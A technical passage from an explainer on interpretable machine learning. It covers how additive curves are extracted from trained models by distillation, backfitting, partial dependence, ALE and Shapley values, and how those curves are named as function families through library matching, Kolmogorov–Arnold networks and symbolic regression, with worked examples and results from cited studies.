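A famous theorem seems at first to contradict this. In the 1950s the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that one can write any continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, using only addition and continuous functions of one variable:

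f(x1, …, xd) = Σ Φq( φq1(x1) + … + φqd(xd) ), with q running from 0 to 2d

Unlike a GAM, the representation has an outer function Φq that takes a whole sum as its input. Composing functions this way makes the representation universal. For example, it can express the product of two positive numbers as x1·x2 = exp(log x1 + log x2).

Unfortunately, the representation that the theorem guarantees is usually no use as an explanation. With three inputs it has 21 inner functions and seven outer ones. The inner functions are continuous, but the standard constructions make them very irregular, with finer and finer detail at every magnification. Anatoli Vitushkin had already shown in 1954 that some smooth functions of several variables can't be built from equally smooth functions of fewer variables, so there is no general way to remove the irregularity. What's more, the inner functions can be the same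 for every f. Even if someone managed to name them, the names would carry no information about the model. All of that information is in the outer functions, whose inputs are mixtures of every factor. (Kolmogorov–Arnold networks borrow the idea of composition but learn smoother functions.)

Some compositions are readable, such as x1·x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4, whose only nonlinear function is the square. This formula makes the product additive in two new factors, the sum and the difference of the inputs, but it explains little unless those factors mean something to the reader. Whether a model counts as additive therefore depends partly on the factors and the link function, which the analyst chooses.

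### Some questions about a GAM remain hard

Some questions about a GAM's predictions are computationally hard even when every curve is available. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) works out how hard several of them are, including finding the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee a yes-or-no decision, whatever the other inputs are.

Suppose the running example approves a case when f is at least 0.9. A case with x1 = 0.25, x2 = 0.9 and x3 = 0.5 has f ≈ 2.52, which is 1.62 above the threshold. Changing x1 could lower the output by up to 2, changing x2 by up to 0.81, and changing x3 by up to 0.71. The last two drops total 1.52, less than the margin of 1.62, so x1 = 0.25 guarantees approval by itself. In general, we can rank the inputs by their largest possible drop and let them vary, starting with the smallest, as long as the total drop stays within the margin.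 This takes very little computation once the lowest point of each curve is known.

Finding that lowest point is the hard part. We can calculate it directly for a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, but a neural network with one input can have a huge number of bends. The function T from the previous section turns a line into a single hump and takes only a few units to compute, yet applying it 20 times produces 524,288 humps. In the table below, "easy" means the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. "Hard" means no method can guarantee this for every case, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

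| Question | Few possible values per input, any curves | Continuous inputs, splines | Continuous inputs, neural networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Fewest inputs to change to reverse it | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Whether an input ever affects a decision | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values for a decision | Hard | Hard | Hard |
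| Shapley values for a numerical output | Easy | Easy | Hard |

The last two rows differ because of the threshold. For a numerical output with independent inputs, the Shapley value of an input is the height of its centred curve, so computing it only requires an average. A threshold turns the sum into a yes-or-no decision, and each input's contribution then depends on the other inputs. Shapley values for decisions become tractable when each input has few possible values and the model's coefficients have limited precision.

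These results concern other questions that people may expect an interpretable model to answer, and don't make it harder to plot or name a curve. Naming a curve can help with some of these questions, because the lowest point of a sine or a square over an interval follows from its formula.

Some methods also work well on ordinary models despite worst-case hardness. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) finds the smallest guaranteeing sets for GAMs whose curves are small neural networks, letting the other inputs vary within a limited range around the case. The method uses a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about every input in a region. It narrows down the lowest point of each curve until it can rank the inputs, then searches the ranking by repeated halving. On a breast-cancer dataset, it took 36 seconds on average and returned 4 inputs,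 whereas two greedy methods took over ten minutes and returned more than 16. On the FICO HELOC credit dataset, it was slower than both but still returned smaller sets.

When a check of 1,000 evenly spaced points replaced each proof, the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting sets on one credit dataset and 25% on FICO HELOC. Plots of curves also rely on sampling, so a narrow dip between two sampled points will not show up, though it can reverse a decision.

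Adding interactions makes the problem much harder. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that finding the smallest guaranteeing set for a model with interactions is as hard in the worst case as for an unrestricted neural network, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of inputs. They found two ways to avoid this difficulty. One is to require a stronger guarantee that holds even if the same input takes different values in different terms of the model. The other is to allow only sparse interactions, so that the inputs fall into small groups that don't interact with each other. On FICO HELOC, their method for sparse models needed 21% of the inputs on average, compared with 55% and 62% for two greedy methods.

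## How is an additive approximation obtained from a trained model?

There are two main ways to get additive curves from a trained model. Distillation fits a whole GAM to the model's outputs. Effect methods compute one curve at a time by changing an input and averaging the effect on the output, and the user then adds up the curves. Most of these methods recover the same curves if the model is additive, but if it has interactions and its inputs are correlated, they can produce curves of different shapes and so lead to different names for the form of the dependence.

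### Distillation

Distillation, which Tan and colleagues used to make their surrogates, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as the rows of the training data without their true answers.
2. Run the model on each of them and record the output.
3. Fit a GAM to these outputs, usually by least squares.
4. Measure the fidelity on inputs that the fit did not use.

For yes-or-no tasks, they recorded the network's log-odds in step 2, since the curves add up on that scale.

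In *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, Schmid (2026) advises against measures to prevent overfitting in step 3, because the model's outputs contain no noise. The surrogate should follow the outputs as closely as possible. A curve can still pass through every queried point and be wrong in between, which is why step 4 is needed. In *midr*, Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) fitted a surrogate with pairwise interactions to a small neural network. The surrogate left unexplained 0.12% of the variance of the network's outputs on the inputs used for fitting and 0.53% on new inputs.

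### Backfitting

A GAM's curves depend on each other, because each has to account for whatever the others leave over. Hastie and Tibshirani fitted theirs by backfitting, which takes the curves in turn:

1. Set β to the average output and every curve to zero.
2. Pick an input, and subtract β and the curves of all the other inputs from the outputs.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remainder as a function of the chosen input, centre it, and put it in place of that input's old curve.
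4. Go on to the next input, and keep cycling until the curves stop changing.

Suppose a model computes y = x1 + x2, where the inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every fitted curve be a straight line.

| Refit | Input | Remainder to fit | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | x1 + x2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | x2 | x2 − 0.5·x1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | x1 | x1 + 0.25·x2 | 1.125 |
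| 4 | x2 | x2 − 0.125·x1 | 0.9375 |
| 5 | x1 | x1 + 0.0625·x2 | 1.03125 |

The first slope is too high because x2 tends to rise with x1, so the line for x1 includes half of x2's effect as well as x1's own. This leaves too little for the line for x2 to fit, so its slope is too low. Each error is −0.5 times the one before, so both slopes approach the correct value of 1.

Each refit multiplies the error in the slope by minus the correlation between the inputs. If the inputs are independent, the first slopes are correct. Bringing the error below 0.01 takes seven refits at a correlation of 0.5 and about 460 at 0.99. If the two inputs are identical, backfitting stops at slopes of 2 and 0, which reproduce the outputs perfectly, but slopes of 1 and 1 would too.

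### Splines, trees and small networks

Real GAMs use something more flexible than straight lines. A penalised spline uses cubic pieces, and the fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty for bending,

λ ∫ f″(x)² dx

where a large λ gives nearly a straight line and a small λ lets the curve follow every wiggle. For a given λ, software can find all the curves at once by solving a system of linear equations. Tan and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out outputs.

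Boosted trees build each curve from many small steps. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine, which *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) describes as gradient boosting with piecewise constant trees. The algorithm cycles through the inputs many times. For each input, it fits a small tree to the current errors using that input alone, then adds a fraction of the tree to the input's curve. Small changes in the data can move the steps, so Tan and colleagues averaged many trees.

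In neural additive models, the third common kind of GAM, small networks represent the curves and are all trained together. Schmid recommends averaging several such models trained from different random starting weights, because the average approximates strongly curved effects better.

These choices affect how easy a function is to recognise. A heavily penalised spline flattens the peaks of a sine and rounds off a sharp corner. Trees keep a sudden jump but turn a smooth curve into a series of steps. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, splines and trees gave similar curves, with the trees slightly more jagged where there were few cases. However, the results of different GAM algorithms sometimes differ more seriously.

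### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence computes main effects by averaging over a dataset. To get the curve for xj at a value z, one sets xj to z in every row, leaves the other inputs as they are, runs the model and averages the outputs. Repeating this over a range of values gives the full curve. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) used 25 values and 300 rows, which takes 7,500 queries per input, in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. The curves need centring before they are added, because otherwise the sum for ten inputs would include the model's average output ten times.

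For y = x1 + x2, partial dependence immediately gives a slope of 1 for x1, whatever the correlation between x1 and x2, because changing x1 in a row does not change x2. Averaging the outputs of existing cases with a given x1 gives a slope of 1.5, the same as the first step of backfitting.

The drawback is that partial dependence creates combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016). The method divides the range of xj into short intervals. For each case in an interval, it queries the model with xj at the lower end and again at the upper end, leaving the other inputs alone. The average difference is the effect of crossing that interval, and adding these differences from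 left to right gives the curve. With very short intervals, this becomes

ALEj(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xj | xj = z] dz

with the integral running from the lowest value of xj up to x. Every query stays within one interval of a real case. For y = x1 + x2, the slope is again 1.

### Shapley values plotted against the input

A Shapley value is an input's share of a single prediction. To calculate it, we reveal a case's inputs one at a time and, at each step, average the model's output over the inputs still hidden. The Shapley value of xj is the change in this average when xj is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Plotting the values for many cases against xj gives a scatter of points, which can be smoothed into a curve.

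*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) proved that if the model is a GAM without interactions, Shapley values recover its curves exactly, even if the inputs are correlated. Because the model is a sum of curves, revealing xj only replaces the average of fj with fj(xj). The change is therefore fj(xj) − E[fj] whatever order the inputs are revealed in, so all the points lie on the centred curve.

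When the model contains interactions, the points scatter vertically, because Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In one of Bordt and von Luxburg's examples, a nearest-neighbour model predicted income from ten inputs. Its Shapley values for age formed a cloud, which became a single curve only after Bordt and von Luxburg separated out the interactions. The scatter is useful because it shows that interactions are present, which a partial dependence plot doesn't show.

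The theorem assumes that the distribution used to average over the hidden inputs does not depend on the values of the revealed ones. Some programs instead average over cases with similar values of the revealed inputs. For y = x1 + x2, where the inputs are normally distributed with zero means, equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley value of x1 is then 1.25·x1 − 0.25·x2, which depends on x2 even though the model is additive.

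### One product, several curves

The methods can disagree when a model has an interaction. Suppose the model computes x1·x2, and the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The table leaves out constants, and for each method the curve for x2 has the same form as the curve for x1.

| Method | Curve for x1 | R² of the summed curves |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 |
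| Accumulated local effects | 0.25·x1² | 0.55 |
| Smoothed Shapley values | 0.25·x1² | 0.55 |
| Distillation by least squares | 0.4·x1² | 0.64 |

When the output is the product x1·x2, partial dependence fixes x1 and averages over all values of x2. Since x2 has mean zero, the curve is flat. ALE uses only cases near each value of x1. The slope of the output with respect to x1 is x2, which averages 0.5·x1 among these cases, and accumulating this slope gives 0.25·x1². Apart from a constant, the Shapley value of x1 is half the product, and averaging it at each value of x1 gives the same curve as ALE. Distillation finds the sum of single-input functions closest to the output, and the squared terms in this sum have larger coefficients.

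Someone naming these curves would report either no effect or a quadratic one, though the model only multiplies its inputs. Each curve is correct for the quantity its method computes, so a functional explanation of a model with interactions should include the method that produced the curve.

### Tests against known curves

*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compared four ways of building an additive explanation: distillation, partial dependence, smoothed Shapley values and a gradient-based method. The gradient-based method multiplied each input by the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input, and averaged the results across cases.

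They first generated 50,000 cases from a sum of eight known one-variable functions, including a cubic, a square root and a cosine, and added two inputs with no effect. A GAM trained directly on this data had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.02. A large neural network had an RMSE of 0.14, and a small one with eight hidden units had an RMSE of 0.46.

The curves distilled from the large network closely matched the true functions except at some sharp features, while the small network's curves looked noticeably different. Partial dependence gave similar results. The GAM could represent the true functions almost perfectly, so the differences must come from the networks. Tan and colleagues checked this in their earlier paper by selecting cases where the large network's curves departed from the true functions. The network's own error rose from 0.14 to 0.17 on those cases, as expected if the curves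 described it correctly.

They then added three interactions to the formula. One was x1·x2, with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. It averages zero for any fixed x1 or x2, so it left both curves unchanged. Another was |x3|^(2|x4|), which averages 1/(2|x4| + 1) over x3. This average adds a sharp peak at zero to the curve for x4, which had been the smooth bump exp(−2·x4²). Tan and colleagues found that the curves from distillation, partial dependence and Shapley values all included this peak, and that the Shapley curve was closest to the expected one.

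The three methods agreed because they all estimate the main effects when the inputs are independent, as they were here. The remaining differences came from estimation, such as the steps in the trees. However, the curve for x4 did not belong to the same family of functions as the one-variable term in the formula, so even a perfect estimate of a main effect can differ from the term in the code.

Another experiment used real data on bicycle rentals, with temperature and "feels-like" temperature as separate inputs that had a correlation of 0.988. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, retrained the network and distilled it again. A bump appeared in the curves for both inputs. They took this as evidence that additive explanations spread effects across correlated inputs. But the retrained network may have used both inputs to predict the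 extra rentals, in which case the curves described the network correctly.

### Which curves reproduce a model best?

The true curves are unknown for real data, but one can still add up the estimated curves and compare the sum with the model's outputs. Tan and colleagues did this for the large network on five datasets. The table gives the RMSE (lower is better), and the scales differ between columns.

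| Method | Bicycle rentals | Loan scores | Telescope signals | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Distillation, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Smoothed Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Gradient times input | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

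Distillation had the lowest error in every case, as expected, because it minimises this error directly. Its advantage was large for loans and negligible for credit. For bicycle rentals, the main limitation was the additive form itself. The distilled curves predicted the true number of rentals with an error of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for the network. When Tan and colleagues added pairwise interactions, the error of 0.98 fell to 0.60.

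A few extreme gradients can also make the gradient method fail badly. For the small network on the telescope data, 16 of them raised the method's error to 35.4, while the other methods' errors stayed below 2.

Selbæk and Hammer compared effect methods on 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, using held-out cases. Adding up the curves gave an average R² of 0.70 for partial dependence, 0.71 for ALE and 0.80 for Shapley values. LIME, which fits a straight-line model around each case, scored 0.54. On simulated data with independent inputs, partial dependence did slightly better than Shapley values, which is consistent with the proof that partial dependence gives the closest sum in that case.

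Much of the gap on the real data came from the height of the curves. When Selbæk and Hammer multiplied each curve by a constant chosen by regression, the four scores rose to 0.81, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.76. This is encouraging for naming the curves, because multiplying a square root or a sine by a constant doesn't change its family. But a good overall score doesn't prove that every curve has the right shape.

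### Explainers tested on models with known contributions

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested explanation methods on models that were sums of known terms, some of which involved several inputs. They compared each term's true contribution with the contribution that the method reported. For a term involving x1 and x2, for example, they used the sum of the contributions reported for those two inputs.

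The table gives the average cosine distance between the true and reported contributions. The distance is 0 if they are in the same proportions and 1 if they are unrelated. MAPLE is another method that fits straight-line models around individual cases, and SHAPR computes Shapley values that account for correlations between inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer did not run SHAPR on datasets with categorical inputs.

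| Dataset and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | Shapley values | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston housing, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS reoffending, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS reoffending, neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO credit, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
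| FICO credit, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST digits, neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

The near-zero errors for Shapley values are consistent with Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse, but the example of y = x1 + x2 suggests a reason, since averaging over similar cases mixes the effect of x2 into the value for x1.

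The low errors probably overstate how well Shapley values recover curves. Shapley values always add up to the prediction, so the total for a separate group of interacting inputs is right even if no curve could describe each input's share. Partial dependence values need not add up to the prediction. A difference in constants may also have raised their error. Carmichael and Scheirer added the true average of each term back to the Shapley values before comparing them, and a partial dependence curve with the right shape but the wrong constant would score badly.

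Shapley values again did best on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, but every method got worse as the formulas gained inputs and interactions. On the real datasets, the methods that best predicted a model's output did not always give the most accurate contributions. For the GAM on credit data, the rank correlation between these two kinds of accuracy was only 0.2.

### Can people read the curves?

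Tan and colleagues also gave each of 50 people with some training in machine learning one kind of explanation of the bicycle-rental network and asked them questions about it. The main comparison, with 24 of these people, was between five additive curves and a decision tree of depth four that used the same five inputs.

Among those who saw the curves, 45% ranked all five inputs correctly, compared with none of those who saw the tree. Three-quarters described the morning and late-afternoon peaks in demand, which nobody found in the tree. A third noticed an error in the data that gave spring lower demand than winter, compared with 8% of those who saw the tree. People who saw the curves took 12 minutes on average, compared with 17.5 for the tree.

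The curves were less useful for calculation. Only 33% of these participants answered correctly when asked how the prediction would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20 at 11 o'clock. In smaller groups that saw explanations with two inputs, 14% answered correctly with curves, 100% with a tree and 83% with a linear formula. The groups were too small for precise comparisons, but the pattern suggests that people are better at seeing shapes than at reading off values. A named function with its constants might help with the calculation, though the study didn't test this.

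### Surrogates that separate out the interactions

An ordinary GAM surrogate has no terms for interactions, so they remain in its error. Some recent surrogates include these terms, which requires a rule for how much of the output to assign to the main effects. For example, x1 + x1·x2 can be split into a main effect of x1 and an interaction of x1·x2, or equally into a main effect of 0.5·x1 and an interaction of 0.5·x1 + x1·x2.

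The R package midr implements maximum interpretation decomposition, which chooses the terms that minimise the squared error. Each interaction must average zero when either of its inputs is fixed, so it can't contain a main effect. midr represents each curve by its values on a grid and fits all the curves together by least squares. If several solutions fit equally well, it chooses the one with the smallest squared effects. For two identical inputs and the model y = x1 + x2, this gives slopes of 1 and 1, whereas backfitting gives 2 and 0. The outputs provide no evidence for preferring either solution.

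Asashiba and colleagues demonstrated the package on a network trained to predict

10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5

plus noise, with five further inputs that had no effect. The surrogate had ten main effects and 45 pairwise interactions, and this is the one that missed 0.53% of the variance on new inputs.

Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid (2024), in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, used a different rule, which they call stacked orthogonality. It requires the sum of all interactions of a given size to be uncorrelated with the sum of all smaller terms. An older method, generalised functional ANOVA, imposes a similar condition on each combination of inputs separately, which leads to large systems of equations. Köhler and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

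1. Query the model on a sample of inputs.
2. Fit a neural additive model with terms for the interactions as well as the single inputs.
3. Starting with the largest interactions, find the part that smaller terms could express and move it down to them.

If x1 and x2 were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a fitted network put their whole product x1·x2 into an interaction term, step 3 would move the product's two linear main effects out of that term. The main effects therefore estimate the same closest sum as ordinary distillation, and the procedure also shows how much variance they explain.

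Schmid reports 90.8% for a random forest that predicts the biological health of streams around Chesapeake Bay from climate, land use and other data, so a GAM would be a good summary of that model. Whether we can learn anything about streams from the curves depends on how well the forest predicts, as Schmid points out.

### Choosing where to query

Statisticians usually have to work with the data available, but someone explaining a model can choose its inputs. They can query the model as densely as they like where data are sparse, or place extra points around a suspected jump. They can also draw the inputs independently, which removes the correlation in the y = x1 + x2 example and lets backfitting find both slopes on the first pass.

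Drawing inputs independently can produce combinations absent from the training data, where nothing constrained the model's outputs. Asashiba and colleagues trained networks on 200 cases in which x1 and x2 were almost equal and the outcome was x1 + x2² plus noise. Over 50 trials, the networks fitted the true function well where there was data and often departed from it elsewhere. Partial dependence averaged over both regions, and its curves departed from the true linear and quadratic effects. ALE and midr used inputs at or near the real cases, and their curves stayed close to the true ones.

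When inputs are correlated, summed partial dependence curves approximate some kinds of model better than others. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.85 between inputs, Selbæk and Hammer found that the summed curves had an R² of about 0.9 for two kinds of tree-based model, but only 0.54 for neural networks and 0.62 for support vector machines. They suggest, but did not test, that the difference arises because a tree's outputs can't go beyond the values it learned, while the smoother models can extrapolate to extreme values.

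They also propose a quick check, which is to rescale the curves by regression and measure how much R² improves on held-out cases. If the inputs are independent, R² should hardly change. At a correlation of 0.85, it rose by 59% for neural networks but only 4% for random forests, so a small improvement doesn't guarantee that the inputs are independent.

The right inputs depend on the purpose of the explanation. Köhler and colleagues allow the user to sample from the training data, a regular grid or any other distribution of interest. Training data suits questions about how the model behaves on typical inputs, while independent draws suit questions about the function itself, including its behaviour on unusual inputs. One can also fit the GAM both ways and compare the curves. If a curve looks like a square root on real cases but not on independent draws, the explanation should describe it as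 a square root only for real cases.

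## How is a curve given the name of a function family?

People usually name a curve by fitting each function in a library of candidates and keeping the best one if it fits well enough. This can pick the wrong function, because different functions can look very alike over a limited range. In the example below, an exponential explains more than 98% of the variance of a curve that is a square function.

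### Matching a curve to a library

Library matching starts from a curve, stored as a table of values, and has five steps:

1. Choose a library of candidate functions g, such as x, x², √x, eˣ and sin x.
2. For each candidate, find the constants that bring a·g(bx + c) + d as close as possible to the curve.
3. Score each fit, usually by R².
4. Charge for complexity, so that a long formula has to fit better than a short one.
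5. Name the family of the best candidate, or refuse to name one if even the best fits badly.

The constants account for any centring or rescaling of the curve, and some are redundant. For the exponential, e^(bx + c) equals e^c·e^(bx), so c only rescales the curve, which a already does. Ordinary linear regression can find a and d, but finding b and c requires a search.

The second term of the running example is x2², with x2 uniform between 0 and 1. If b = 1 and c = 0, only a and d are left to fit, so R² is the squared correlation between g(x) and x². For the line, g(x) = x, and the covariance of x and x² is 1/4 − 1/2·1/3 = 1/12. The variances of x and x² are 1/12 and 4/45, so R² is 15/16.

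| Candidate | R² |
|---|---|
| √x | 0.82 |
| x | 0.94 |
| x³ | 0.97 |
| eˣ | 0.984 |
| x² | 1 |

The exponential is the wrong family here, but it fits with an R² of 0.984, which would be excellent in most applied statistics. At x = 3 the fitted exponential gives 11.4, where the square gives 9. If b can vary too, the exponential's R² rises to 0.998. A high R² therefore doesn't establish that the named family is the right one. The square is chosen because it is in the library and because the curve contains no error, and a user can't assume that either condition will hold.

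The errors of a fit contain more information than its R². The exponential with b = 1 is 0.10 too low at x = 0, 0.04 too high in the middle and 0.07 too low at x = 1. Random noise would scatter the errors, so a smooth pattern like this means the shape is wrong.

The result of step 4 depends partly on how the researcher chooses to penalise complexity. In *KAN-SR*, Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025) multiply a candidate's mean squared error by 5 for each unit of complexity, and they set the units by hand. Suppose the library had no square, and the exponential counted as one unit more complex than the line. The exponential's error is about a quarter of the line's, but the extra unit would multiply it by 5, so the line would win. Another common rule, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), adds log n per constant to n times the logarithm of the error, where n is the number of points, and picks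 the lowest score. With 1,000 points, the exponential's better fit lowers its score by about 1,380 and an extra constant raises it by about 7, so the exponential would win easily. Both answers are wrong, and they differ only because the penalties differ. BIC also treats every point as a separate noisy observation, so reading a million points off the same curve makes its penalty negligible without adding any new information.

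### Older statistical methods

Statisticians were choosing between function families long before machine learning. In 1964, George Box and David Cox proposed transforming a variable to (y^λ − 1)/λ, which becomes log y as λ approaches 0. Estimating λ then amounts to choosing between a square, a line, a square root, a logarithm and the powers in between. Fractional polynomials, which Patrick Royston and Douglas Altman introduced in 1994, instead use a fixed library of the powers −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 stands for the logarithm, and usually combine at most two of them.

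Alternating conditional expectations, a 1985 method by Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman, starts with curves instead. It estimates a smooth transformation of each input and of the outcome so that the transformed inputs add up as closely as possible to the transformed outcome. The analyst then looks at each curve and guesses a formula for it.

Tests can also check whether a named family is adequate. One such test fits the family and a smooth curve to the same data, then checks whether the smooth curve fits better by more than noise alone would produce. These tests don't transfer well to a model's outputs, which have no noise. With enough queries, a test would reject every family that isn't exactly right, including a square that is off by a thousandth, so the user has to decide how large an error matters.

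### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) combine curve fitting and library matching in one model. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put a learned one-variable function on every connection of a neural network, and each unit only adds up its inputs. Each function is a spline plus a multiple of a fixed smooth function. A KAN with no hidden units is a GAM. With more layers, some curves take sums of other curves as their inputs.

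Liu, Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with the function exp(sin(πx) + y²), whose formula an imagined user wants to recover from samples:

1. The user trains a KAN with five intermediate units. A penalty on the average size of the curves shrinks those that aren't needed.
2. The software deletes the units whose incoming or outgoing curves are close to zero, which leaves one unit and three curves.
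3. The user recognises the curves as a sine, a square and an exponential, or asks the software for suggestions. To fit a library function, the software tries a grid of values for b and c and finds a and d by linear regression.
4. The user trains the constants of the whole formula together.

The result is the correct formula, with 3.14 in place of π. The last step also checks the names. Retraining the constants brings the error down to the limit of the computer's precision, which would not normally happen if one of the names were wrong.

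Real data rarely allow such a clear check. In *Baseflow identification via explainable AI with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, Liu, Roy and colleagues (2024) used data from 378 river catchments in the United States to study how the share of precipitation that becomes baseflow, the slow and steady part of a river's flow, depends on the dryness of the climate. Their final KAN was a single curve. Five library functions matched it, with R² ranging from 0.9986 for the exponential to 0.9993 for the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The team preferred tanh, partly because it is bounded and so suits a process with natural limits. The difference of 0.0007 is weak evidence for choosing tanh, since the formula explained only about 74% of the variance in catchments held back for testing. A decaying exponential also levels off, which weakens the physical argument.

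In KANs with several layers, the curves may not look like anything in the library even when the outputs are right. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) gives the example of a KAN that fits sin(x + y²) fairly well although none of its curves resembles the sine or the square. Many different sets of curves can produce the same output, and nothing in training favours the set that matches the formula as a person would write it. A GAM has less of this freedom, because if its inputs are independent, only the vertical positions of its curves are arbitrary.

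### Putting the library into training

In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) try to prevent unrecognisable curves by using the library during training. In their version, S2KAN, each curve is a weighted sum of library functions, sines and cosines of fixed frequencies, and a spline. Every term has a gate that training can close, and the training objective adds a penalty for each gate that stays open. The penalty for a spline is 15 times that for a named function, so training tends to keep the spline only where the named functions fit poorly.

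They also introduce a measure called symbolic fidelity. It is the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can match with

R² ≥ 1 − ε²

The short formula is a sum of up to J terms of the form a·g(bx + c), plus a constant. A curve counts as active if it contributes more than 1% of the variance at the unit it feeds into. Bagrow and Bongard use ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, which require an R² of 0.99 and 0.9999 respectively. In the earlier example, the exponential with b = 1 fails both thresholds as a match for x². With b free, it passes the looser threshold but fails the stricter one.

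The table compares S2KANs with standard KANs on four real datasets. Each figure is the median of 30 fits, from ten data splits with three random starts each. The last two columns give symbolic fidelity for a single term and the stricter threshold.

| Dataset | R² on test data, KAN | R² on test data, S2KAN | Constants, KAN | Constants, S2KAN | Fidelity, KAN | Fidelity, S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
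| Noise from aircraft wings | 0.911 | 0.912 | 450 | 104 | 10.5% | 22.4% |
| Strength of concrete | 0.915 | 0.894 | 6,720 | 76 | 0% | 77.8% |
| Power-plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 375 | 37 | 0% | 35.5% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 450 | 61 | 0% | 19.4% |

The networks lost little or no accuracy and became much smaller, but on three of the four datasets most of the S2KANs' curves could not be named with a single term at the stricter threshold. The comparison also somewhat favours S2KAN, because the functions used for scoring (x, x² and sine) were among those it trained with. Bagrow and Bongard point this out, and add that a network made entirely of nameable curves can still give an unreadable formula.

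S2KANs were less accurate than standard KANs across ten standard test formulas, each tried with three network shapes. The typical error was at most 1% of the output's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 configurations for standard KANs, compared with 23 for S2KANs. For sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1, one S2KAN configuration had a median R² of only 0.80.

A named term can suggest the wrong shape for a curve, as in the concrete data. Concrete gains strength as it ages, quickly at first and then more slowly. In one S2KAN that Bagrow and Bongard examined, the largest contribution to this effect came from a linear function of the logarithm of age, passed through a function with two trigonometric terms. The sum of these terms rises steadily over the ages studied, and Bagrow and Bongard warn that the trigonometric terms don't imply a periodic response. The terms are convenient pieces for building a rising curve,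 much as spline pieces would be.

The smaller networks produced more plausible curves. Standard KANs predicted that strength would fall by more than 1 megapascal at some point for 63.5% of the concrete recipes, compared with 8.8% for S2KANs. The two methods also differed in their training objectives, so the named functions may not be the reason for the improvement.

### Symbolic regression on a learned curve

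Library matching can return only functions that someone has listed. Symbolic regression instead builds candidates from smaller parts, usually the four arithmetic operations and basic functions such as sine and exponential. A typical program keeps a population of formulas, alters and recombines them at random, and favours those that are short and fit well. It can therefore find x·e^(−x) even if the user listed only x, the exponential and multiplication.

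To name a learned curve, one runs the search on the curve's values instead of the original data. This makes the search easier because one can sample the curve at as many points as needed. But a larger space of formulas contains more wrong formulas that fit closely, so the problem with R² gets worse.

KAN-SR uses several ideas that also apply to GAMs. Before looking for formulas, it checks whether the function splits into a sum. It divides the inputs into two groups and tests whether

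f ≈ fA + fB − f0

where fA is the output with group B fixed at its average values, fB is the output with group A fixed, and f0 is the output with both fixed. If the test succeeds, the program can treat each group separately. It runs a similar test for products. If simple formulas fail, it can take the logarithm or exponential of the output and try again, much as a statistician might try another link function. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez also let users add functions from their own field, such as the Michaelis–Menten curve from biochemistry. One weakness is that the program returns its best equation even when nothing has met its accuracy threshold. A user who ignores the error would take a failed search for a successful one.

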